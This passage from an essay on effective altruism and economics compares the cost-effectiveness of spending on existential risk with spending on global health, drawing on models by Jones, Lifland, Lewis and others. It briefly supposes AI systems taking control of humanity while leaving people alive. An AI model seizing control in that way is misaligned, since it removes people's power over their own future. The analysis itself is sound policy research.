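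The pandemic spending has better support, because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic part of the programme costs. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the chance in any year is about 1%, and the programme would have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

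No comparable record exists for AI, but the AI budget is only $10 billion. On its own, that spending breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the decade's risk by about one chance in 50,000.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

Shulman and Thornley test a single programme. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best total budget for one danger. (An earlier paper of his weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction, which is a separate question.) In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent that way would do her no more good than another dollar of consumption. The best budget then satisfies

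*s*/(1−*s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

On the left, *s* is the share of income spent on safety and 1−*s* is the share left for consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which extinction risk falls when the safety budget rises by 1%. *δ* is the remaining extinction risk, and *V* is the discounted value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. While the best safety budget is small, doubling *η*, *δ* or *V* roughly doubles it.

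For a rough answer, Jones takes *η* to be 0.01 and *δ* to be 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, so he sets *V* at 180. The product of the three is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would take it only to 0.625%. Jones also lowers the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. The best budget comes out at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one assumption at a time:

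| Case | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
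| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Only the last row includes people who are not yet alive. Adding a future generation as large as the present one less than doubles the budget.

As a rough rule, the best budget is zero when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth. If the initial risk were 0.1%, or if money were a fifth as effective, it would buy less than a dollar's worth, and the best budget would be zero. To see how often this happens, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 12.8%.

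Jones kept these numbers as he revised the paper, but he became a little less confident about them. In his January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", and by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". In his August slides, he presented the same simulation results and concluded that it is "straightforward" to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. In the abstract of the published book chapter, he still states that at least 1% a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. In a January interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones repeated the 1% figure, by then more than $310 billion a year, and said that the right number is far higher than current spending.

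### A problem with the large budgets

The baseline results are hard to reconcile. Jones calculates that removing all of the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet he derives a budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, and that spending removes only two thirds of that half. People would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

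The reason seems to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he works out what the spending costs. His informal argument in the introduction does not have this problem, because there he takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk of death and spreads it over ten or twenty years.

Correcting the model to count the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, because the size of the risk and the value of life enter the model only as a product. The best budget would then be 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. It would be zero for any risk below about 2.4%, including Jones's baseline of 1%. It would also be zero in most of the simulations that cap the risk at 2%.

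This weakens the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify enormous spending, but the case for large budgets still holds for anyone who accepts a higher estimate of the risk. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The case also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and Jones is far more pessimistic about this than Shulman and Thornley. They expect $400 billion, a little over 1% of a year's American GDP, to cut the total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would cut the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, the first few hundred billion dollars are well worth spending even when the risk is 1%. Neither side has data on this. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential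 Risk?”*, questions whether it is clear what the investment would consist of. Many proposals for reducing the danger would also slow or redirect AI development, so people would give up some of the benefits of AI as well as the money.

Jones also assumes that extra spending never makes the danger worse. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his paper, observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If some of them are right, a bigger budget could do harm unless someone can tell the helpful projects from the harmful ones.

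### Newer estimates of the risks

Shulman and Thornley combine three risk estimates that Ord gave in 2020, and the surveys and reports they compare them with mostly date from 2022 or earlier. Jones uses a more recent survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. For the other two dangers, Shulman and Thornley give forecasts made in 2025 on Metaculus, a website that combines users' forecasts of future events.

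| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10%, existential catastrophe | 5% or 10%, existential catastrophe (median in the 2024 survey) |
| Engineered pandemic | 3%, existential catastrophe | 7.6%, at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 (Metaculus) |
| Nuclear war | 5%, full-scale war | 11%, thermonuclear war before 2070 (Metaculus) |

The newer numbers are no reason to think that Ord's were much too high, but they do not measure the same events. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, far short of the 5 billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition. A war meets the Metaculus definition if two countries each detonate at least 50 sizeable nuclear devices outside their own territory, and such a war might also kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

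One study that Shulman and Thornley cite estimates that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that kills 5.5 billion people on average, mainly because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some scientists doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe, and Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions.

The estimates for AI are a poor fit for a different reason. An existential catastrophe need not kill anybody, as the permanent tyranny shows, and the 2022 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment" together. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole of Ord's 10% as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. Somebody who expects AI systems to take control but leave most people alive would have to lower that figure, because a value of life doesn't measure what it is worth to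 avoid living under a tyranny. Using Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics creates an error in the other direction, because it leaves out any pandemic that kills 5 billion people but lets humanity recover.

Timing may matter more than either. Ord's 10% assumes a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and spreading that risk evenly over the century puts only about one percentage point in the next ten years. But researchers in the 2022 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. The sooner such systems arrive, the more of the risk from AI falls within the lifetimes of people alive today, the only people counted here.

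None of these numbers is a measured frequency. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. Lashkari lists overconfidence and framing among the likely biases in the 2024 survey. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the survey's questions were written from the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. The estimates can support the claim that the risk is well above zero, but they can't establish whether it is 1% or 10%. In Jones's model, once the units are consistent, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk.

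### Prices for small risks and the death of everyone

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce small risks, so the figure may not hold for large ones. Somebody who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death values her life at $10 million by this measure, but she probably doesn't have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death. Even a 1% risk poses a problem, because avoiding it would be worth $100,000 at the same rate, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

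This objection is minor for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost each American about $1,200 over the decade and lower their risk of death by about one in 1,800. That is similar to the purchases the official figures come from. The objection is more serious for budgets of 15% of GDP, though Jones partly allows for it by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption does more harm than the one before.

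It is less clear how to price a disaster that kills everyone at once. Both calculations add up the values of individual lives, treating human extinction as equivalent to 8 billion separate deaths. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this assumption against government spending on asteroids. She estimates that the United States has spent no more than about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them, and guesses that this has halved the danger. Over ten years, the chance of an impact that wipes out the American population falls by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves some 4,000 expected lives. That comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

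Chevalier's figure is probably too low, because she treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Leaving those asteroids out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the official values. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything.

One explanation is that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also suggests that voters find it hard to judge tiny probabilities, so nobody presses the government to spend more. That seems more likely to me than indifference, because only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. Either way, the asteroid budget is evidence of how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right. Cost-benefit analysis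 exists partly to correct spending that follows public attention instead of the size of the risk.

Lashkari also questions treating a guess at the probability as a known chance. A cautious planner might instead choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic assumptions she finds credible. Such a planner will spend more if she is unsure how large the risk is, but may spend nothing if she is unsure whether the spending works.

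### Who has a reason to pay

A programme can be worth far more to a country than it costs and still not be worthwhile for anyone in a position to start it. If a scientist's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then at $11.8 million a life, that reduction is worth nearly $4 billion to the American public but only about $12 to her. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, because many people would benefit from a safer world but very few have a personal interest in working for one. Politicians also have little to gain. In his 2021 interview, Shulman gave the example of flood defences, which get money for a few years after a major flood and then lose it as memories fade, although the chance of another flood has not changed.

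Countries face the same temptation. Chevalier observes that a government can reserve vaccines for its own citizens, but preventing an extinction protects the whole world, so other countries may prefer to let it pay. A country that limits its own AI development may even encourage rivals to take more risks. Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in the shared benefit, because countries that negotiated an agreement could jointly fund a project that none would find worthwhile alone. For example, a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures.

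The companies that build AI are in a similar position. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma: each laboratory thinks that the others will race ahead whatever it does, and that it may as well lead because it is more careful. He has suggested taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

The cost-benefit case gives citizens a selfish reason to want their government to act, but almost no selfish reason to spend their own careers or fortunes on the problem. Anyone who does so for the benefits alone has to care about other people. Shulman and Thornley expect much of this work to fall to longtermists, because longtermists care about present people as well as future ones. Someone who cares enough about strangers alive today also has a reason to do it.

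## Whether the case survives comparison with other ways to save lives

A programme that passes a government's cost-benefit test may still be a poor choice for a donor if the same money would save more people elsewhere. The four programmes in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a page updated in September 2025, save a life for an estimated $3,500 to $5,500. The US Department of Transportation will spend $11.8 million to prevent one death. At $4,500 per life, that money would save about 2,600 people, most of them young children.

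The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose for the US government would cost $400 billion and save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, or $80,000 per life. Using their best guess of its effect, the cost is $16,000 per life. Both figures are far below the millions of dollars the government pays to save a life, but a donor who cares equally about people everywhere could save several times as many lives for the same money by funding bednets.

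People choosing careers face the same comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, health services and agencies in Britain and the United States will pay over $1 million to save a life. A year's work at a charity like the Malaria Consortium might therefore do as much for health as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. A graduate who is convinced that governments should spend far more on AI safety may still not know whether to work on that or on malaria.

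### Lifland's estimates

In August 2022, Eli Lifland tested the claim that reducing existential risk would be a top priority even for someone who gave no weight to future people. He was suspicious because it would be quite a coincidence if the same work ranked highest whether one counted all future generations or none. For each kind of work, he calculated the cost per present life saved in expectation.

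| Work | Assumptions | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Pandemics | $2.5 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk to 8 billion people | about $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

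For AI, Lifland used an estimate that 80,000 Hours had made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He guessed that the money would have to continue for thirty years, which makes $3 billion, and took the 10% risk from Ord. The cost per life is then

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375.

If the spending had to continue for a century, a life would cost $1,250. Lifland was also unsure whether 80,000 Hours' 1% figure, itself a guess, meant 1% of the risk or a full percentage point. He chose the smaller effect, 1% of the risk. On the other reading, a life would cost about $38.

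For pandemics, he started from a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. With Ord's 3% risk, that gives

$250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.03 × 0.01) = $104,167,

or more than twenty times the cost of saving a life through global health. The paper called its estimate conservative, so Lifland supposed that the work might really be ten to a hundred times as effective, at $10,000 to $1,000 per life. He chose $1,000 because the same work would probably also prevent deaths in smaller pandemics, which are much more likely. This is a good reason to lower the figure, but it doesn't tell us to divide by a hundred. If we divide by only ten, pandemic work costs more than twice as much per life as global health.

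The nuclear figure uses the 40% chance of some nuclear war as if it were the chance of one that kills 5 billion people. With Ord's 5% chance of full-scale war, the cost rises from $1,250 to $10,000. Lifland also says he assumes nuclear risk is as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but he allows $25 billion for removing 1% of the nuclear risk, ten times what his final pandemic figure implies. If he had treated the two alike, the nuclear figure would have been $125, the lowest in the table.

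The animal figure converts reduced suffering into an equivalent number of human lives, so it depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. Lifland used an estimate that sets an animal's moral weight in proportion to its number of neurons. A commenter objected that this was close to the most pessimistic plausible assumption. The commenter argued that if future people do not count, work on factory farming could easily be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk.

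Lifland gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential-risk work in general. He based this on a proposed fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. As another commenter noted, this is what the fund would be willing to pay, and there may not be any projects available at that price. Some of the projects the fund's proposer favoured would help civilisation recover from a disaster but would not save most of the people alive when it struck.

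Lifland concluded that the three kinds of work were about equally cost-effective. He counted estimates within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other as about equal, because his inputs could easily be wrong by that much.

### What later money achieves

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, replied that the estimates ignore diminishing returns. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. A new donation adds to that total, so he thought it would probably do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion.

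In Todd's rough model, each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so each extra dollar does a tenth as much good at the higher level. Applying his range to Lifland's AI figure, saving a life through AI safety costs between $3,750 and $37,500, which is slightly cheaper than global health at the low end and eight times as expensive at the high end.

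He had already calculated a break-even point in a newsletter, assuming that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $3,000. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves nearly 80 million present lives, so it is cheaper per life than the charities if it costs less than $234 billion. Todd thought that the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more, which would remove most of the cost advantage.

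Lifland was less sure that AI safety had any easy early gains, since researchers had not yet settled on basic methods. He was also unsure whether past work, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects that funders could support.

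A commenter who had built similar models reported that AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion spent. The field could spend that much fairly soon. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates that philanthropists gave the field $220 million in 2025. In its main scenario, they offer $6.84 billion a year from 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders may be able to turn shares into cash. That would total about $55 billion by the end of 2035, well into the range Todd had in mind.

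Chuzeville warns that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and almost all the new money depends on those two sources. He also thinks the field could use only $920 million well in 2028. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and a field that small cannot suddenly spend billions well.

Giving is already rising quickly, however. According to *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy had directed a total of $89 million to AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, although other funders may count some of the same money. People who give to AI safety now should expect their donations to achieve less than Lifland's 2022 figure implies, unless they know of a good project that these funders have missed.

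### People who die before the danger arrives

Lifland applied a century of risk to the 8 billion people alive in 2022, but most of them will die of other causes before the century is over. As a commenter pointed out, a catastrophe in 2090 would kill far fewer of them than one next year, and those it killed would be old and lose fewer years of life.

We can estimate the size of the error with figures from Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), which puts humanity's average age at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, leaving the average person 32.5 years. If the danger is the same in every year of the century, that person faces only 32.5% of the total. Lifland's $3 billion then saves 2.6 million present people instead of 8 million, and the cost per life rises from $375 to about $1,150.

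The correction is larger if we count years of life. A person with 40 years left who dies in the catastrophe loses only 20 of them on average, because it could come at any time in those 40 years. If people's remaining years are spread evenly between 0 and 65, Lifland's AI figure rises from about $12 to $53 per year of life saved. Saving a child from malaria costs $75 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. AI safety is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from more than sixfold to about 1.4-fold.

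The table shows what each correction does to the AI figure.

| Assumption | Cost per present life |
|---|---|
| Lifland's estimate | $375 |
| Present people die off over the century | about $1,150 |
| Later money is 10 times less effective | $3,750 |
| Later money is 10 times less effective, and present people die off | about $11,500 |
| Later money is 100 times less effective | $37,500 |
| Later money is 100 times less effective, and present people die off | about $115,000 |

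Lewis calls his figure for remaining life "very naive", and it is probably too low, because people aged 38 can expect to reach an older age than newborns can. If they have 40 years left on average, the replacement correction alone gives about $940 per life.

The timing of the risk matters more. If all of it falls within the next twenty years, about 85% of today's people will still be alive in an average year of that period, and the cost is only about $440. 80,000 Hours reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence has fallen from fifty years away to five since 2020. Anyone who accepts such a forecast can mostly ignore the replacement correction for AI, but has reason to worry that a thirty-year spending plan would be far too slow.

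The correction does not apply on some person-affecting views. Lewis distinguishes views that count only people who exist now from views that count everyone who will exist anyway. A bomb with a thousand-year timer will harm people when it goes off, even though none of them is alive today. On a view that counts those victims, Lifland was right to use the full population.

A donor has to apply the same view to every row of Lifland's table. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign for better cages mostly helps birds that have not hatched yet, and it has almost no value if only those alive today count. Most global health work keeps its value, because GiveWell commits donations to its main fund within six months and many of the children they help have already been born. Counting only the living therefore makes AI safety three times as expensive, but it also removes the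 chicken campaign, its closest competitor.

### Why Lewis's estimate is so much higher

Lewis wanted to correct the common belief that reducing existential risk matters only if the total view is true. If all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 had died at once, he calculated, they would have lost 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project that removes 1% of the risk for $1 billion a year. In one year the project saves

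247 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 years of life,

at about $4,000 each. When Lewis let the inputs vary, he got an average of $9,200 per year of life and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

The $9,200 figure makes the work look less cost-effective than his own assumptions imply. In his model, $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or one year for every $3,000. He seems to have got the higher figure by averaging the cost per year over many simulated cases, including some where the project achieves very little and the cost per year is enormous. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 years or a million. The cost per year is either $10,000 or $1,000, which averages $5,500. But the project saves 550,000 years in expectation, at about $1,800 each, and a donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use that lower figure.

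Both numbers are well below the $30,000 or more that rich countries pay for a year of healthy life, but far above the $75 or so it costs through malaria prevention. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was a good buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but unlikely to be the best one.

Without the replacement correction, Lifland's AI figure is about $12 per year of life, roughly 1/350 of the $4,000 in Lewis's simple calculation. Two assumptions explain nearly all of the difference. Lifland's estimate of the risk is ten times as high, and he assumes that $3 billion removes 1% of the century's risk, whereas Lewis's project would cost $100 billion over the century. Moral philosophy explains little of the difference, because neither estimate gives any weight to people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Lewis makes the same point and notes that his inputs were conservative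 by the standards of people in the field.

The comments under *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* show how easily such figures change with the assumptions. One reader misread the project as a single payment of $1 billion that would protect humanity for a century, and got a cost of about $40 per year of life. Another assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of a 10% risk from AI, which gives $125 per life.

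Another commenter questioned what it means to save a life. On one account of why death is bad, a baby has a weaker interest in its own future than a 20-year-old, because it has little psychological connection to the person it would become. Malaria programmes mostly save children under five, so this account lowers their value relative to work that protects people of all ages. But it also gives less weight to anyone's distant future, which reduces the value of preventing extinction too.

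### Alexander's $30 million

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander expected $30 million to cut the chance of apocalypse by much more than one in a million, the point at which it would match the health charities. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious. Alexander's break-even point is equivalent to a cost of $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, and even the proposed fund hoped to pay up to $1 billion for the same reduction. That limit is a third of the break-even cost, and it would not be surprising if estimates this rough were off by a factor of three.

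Alexander had also said that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities. Lifland agreed that the estimates are imprecise, but pointed out that people have to act on them anyway. One day's work by an average AI safety researcher probably changes the risk by a millionth or less, and the researcher still has to decide whether the day is well spent.

Lifland's own AI figure supports Alexander's case more than this reply suggests. If $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk, it lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the reduction Alexander's case needs. But Todd's smallest penalty for later money would cancel all of that advantage.

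Alexander then questioned whether the comparison mattered to anyone. Ordinary people, he argued, would not do a calculation to choose between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages. Effective altruists were not following the ranking either, since they were spending more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. A perfect philosopher would first have to solve other puzzles, such as whether human extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming. Alexander considered the value of future people just one of a dozen such questions.

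Lifland answered that he was mainly concerned with how to persuade people to work on existential risk, and that they should hear the real reasons. He did not want big funders to put all their money into AI based on his table. But he thought that if a dozen puzzles could each overturn a ranking based on present lives, that was a reason to count future people too, because there could be enough of them to outweigh the other considerations.

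Alexander also asked whether longtermism would change anything once funders had paid for the best projects. Lifland thought it would be very surprising if it didn't, because a donor who counts future people should be willing to pay more for the same reduction in risk. This seems right, since once the next project costs $20,000 for each present life it saves, a donor who counts only the living will give to malaria charities instead, because they save lives for less.

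Alexander admitted that his longtermism amounted to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland noticed that the original essay did not mention this feeling. The feeling matters because someone who shares it is counting more than present lives.

### Worthwhile, competitive or best

Existential-risk work is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs by ordinary public standards. Even the highest cost in the table of corrections, $115,000 per life, is far below the $1 million or more that rich countries will pay to save one. Lewis's estimate of $9,200 per year of life, or about $300,000 per life, is also below that threshold. The work would fail this test only if it achieved much less than these estimates assume or made matters worse.

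Existential-risk work is competitive if it saves the lives of people alive today about as cheaply as the best health charities do. At $4,500 per life, $1 billion given to those charities saves about 222,000 people. To match that, the same sum spent on existential-risk work has to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 36,000. If the danger is spread over a century and only people alive now count, the reduction has to be about one in 12,000. Lifland's AI estimate implies one in 3,000, while the cautious estimate by Greaves and MacAskill was one in 100,000. Both are guesses, so a donor can reasonably believe that AI safety is competitive but cannot claim to have shown it.

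The best projects may still be far better than the average. Lifland thought that some grants to AI safety groups were much more cost-effective than the last dollar spent in the field. The same is true of careers, where a person's abilities matter. Under an early model's assumptions, 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point, saving about 800 present lives per researcher per year. One of the model's builders, who described it in the comments under *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, later thought its results were at least ten to a hundred times too optimistic. If each researcher achieves a hundredth as much, the figure is eight lives a year, which someone in another job could match by giving $36,000 a year to GiveWell's charities. A well-paid lawyer with no gift for research might then do more good by donating than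 by working in AI safety, while the reverse might hold for a talented researcher on a modest salary.

Existential-risk work is the top priority only if it beats every alternative, including animal welfare. None of these estimates shows that it does for someone who counts only those alive today. Lewis thought it unlikely but not outlandish that the work would come first on that basis, since a person who believes the risk is high or easy to reduce could reach that conclusion. Todd thought existential risk might be the top issue counting present lives alone, but wasn't clearly so, and that giving moderate weight to future generations would be enough to put it first.

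## Concern for descendants and for humanity's survival

Most people fall somewhere between caring only about those alive today and thinking the far future outweighs everything else. They care about their children and grandchildren, and hope that their language, church or football club will outlast them. Whether this concern is enough to make existential-risk work the top priority depends on how far into the future it extends.

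### Counting a few centuries of births

At the expensive end of Todd's range, AI safety saves a present life for $37,500, while a health charity saves one for $4,500. The two match if extinction would cost 8.3 times as many lives as the eight billion it would end at once, or about 67 billion. Some 59 billion of those would have to be people not yet born. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate it takes

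59 billion ÷ 130 million ≈ 450 years

to reach the total. A donor who counts everyone born in the next 450 years, and nobody after that, should therefore be indifferent between the two. That is about fifteen generations, as far ahead of us as the 1570s are behind.

Counting fewer births lowers the price a donor should accept for each present life, and counting more raises it:

| Later births that count | Lives at stake | Price per present life that matches a health charity |
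|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | $4,500 |
| Next 30 years | 12 billion | $6,700 |
| Next 100 years | 21 billion | $11,800 |
| Next 450 years | 67 billion | $37,500 |
| Next 1,000 years | 138 billion | $78,000 |
| Next 10,000 years | 1.3 trillion | $740,000 |

A century of births roughly covers a person's children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Someone whose concern extends no further than these generations should still choose the health charity if Todd's upper figure is right.

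Humanity also has to survive long enough for these people to be born. At the constant risk of 20% per century in Thorstad's model, surviving this century secures about five centuries' worth of births in expectation, or 65 billion. That is barely enough, no matter how far into the future the donor counts.

The comparison also assumes that saving a child from malaria adds only one life. If later births count, the child's descendants should count too. If each generation replaced itself, those descendants would add about fifteen lives over 450 years for every child saved, and the health charity would stay ahead. The calculation works only if saving a child leaves later generations about the same size. That is plausible to the extent that parents have fewer children when more of them survive.

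All of this treats a birth that never happens as a loss equal to a death, which a person-affecting view denies. Yet many people who would never count births this way still think extinction would be terrible for some reason beyond the deaths. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference seems to be that other people will live on after them.

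### Projects that need later people

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) tried to explain why humanity's survival matters to us. By "the afterlife" Scheffler, who does not believe in life after death, means other people living on after we die. He asks each reader to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

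Scheffler expects that most of us would feel profound dismay if we knew the asteroid was coming. Part of it would be horror that everyone we love will die suddenly, but he sets that aside to look at what else we would lose. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time, so a scientist who knew about the asteroid might see little reason to continue. People might also see little reason to pursue political reform or put up new buildings, and many would no longer want children. He is less sure about novels and works of history, and thinks comfort and pleasure would suffer least.

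Scheffler argues that this is not just a case of people giving up on goals they cannot reach. He points out that scientists already work cheerfully towards cures that they expect to arrive after their own deaths, but would be put off if they expected everyone else to die soon afterwards. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

He also thinks the future feels less alien if people outlive us, "more like a party one had to leave early". Children can provide this link to the future, but so can friends, a nation or a tradition, and he deliberately avoids resting the argument on parenthood. In a second scenario, which the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* compares to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans become infertile. Nobody dies early, so any remaining dismay must come from the absence of future generations.

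Scheffler's argument doesn't need a longtermist premise. The scientist who loses the point of her work is alive now, so someone with a person-affecting view can add her loss to the present-generation case. The argument also covers a fairly short period, since a cure for cancer needs decades of research and then some generations of patients. Scheffler knows that humanity will end eventually but doesn't suggest that this makes research pointless today. His argument gives us a strong reason to want people to be alive in 2200, but hardly any reason to prefer a million more years to ten thousand.

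It is also hard to say how large the loss would be. A scientist who gave up cancer research might find enough worth doing in friendship or music for her life to go about as well. Scheffler admits that his predictions are conjectures about a situation nobody has faced, and he makes them only for people who share his attitudes. If survival matters as much as he thinks, people should pay more to prevent extinction than to prevent the same number of separate deaths, but the asteroid budgets Chevalier examined are weak evidence that they don't.

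Toby Handfield, another philosopher, agrees that the main reasons to prolong the species come from particular attachments and projects. He thinks impartial reasons may support survival for a while but will probably favour extinction eventually. Our descendants could then face a conflict between loyalty to the people and projects they love and an impartial duty to let the species end.

### The chain of generations

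In *The precipice*, Ord gives several reasons to protect humanity that do not depend on how many people come later. One draws on Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Ord argues that we cannot repay the roughly ten thousand generations who passed on what they learned, and can only pass it on in turn. If humanity died out through our carelessness, we would be the generation that failed to do so.

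In his argument from civilisational virtue, Ord treats humanity as a single agent that can be wise or foolish. Someone who risked the rest of her life for a small pleasure this afternoon would be imprudent, and Ord thinks humanity shows the same fault when it neglects risks to its whole future. He also considers the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case nothing could take our place.

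The Burkean reason would be just as strong if humanity had only three centuries left, because the duty is to hand something on, whatever happens afterwards. The argument from prudence is closer to longtermism. Gambling with the rest of one's life is foolish mainly because so much of it is left, and the same is true of a species gambling with its future.

Ord prefers a broad definition on which someone moved by the Burkean chain is a longtermist too, though he says his case does not depend on the label. MacAskill's weaker definition fits such a person if protecting future generations is one of her main moral priorities. But she need not accept the usual premise for strong longtermism, that extinction is worse the more people it prevents from existing. People who disagree about whether she is a longtermist may therefore disagree only about the word. Ord's definition makes it much easier to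 say that existential-risk work depends on longtermism, because it counts most reasons for wanting humanity to survive as longtermist.

None of these reasons determines how much to spend on reducing existential risk. A government moved by the thought of ten thousand generations still doesn't know whether to pay $1 billion or $100 billion to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Ord makes the modest suggestion that the world spend at least a hundred times as much as it does now, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually 1% of its income.

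### Humanity as something worth keeping

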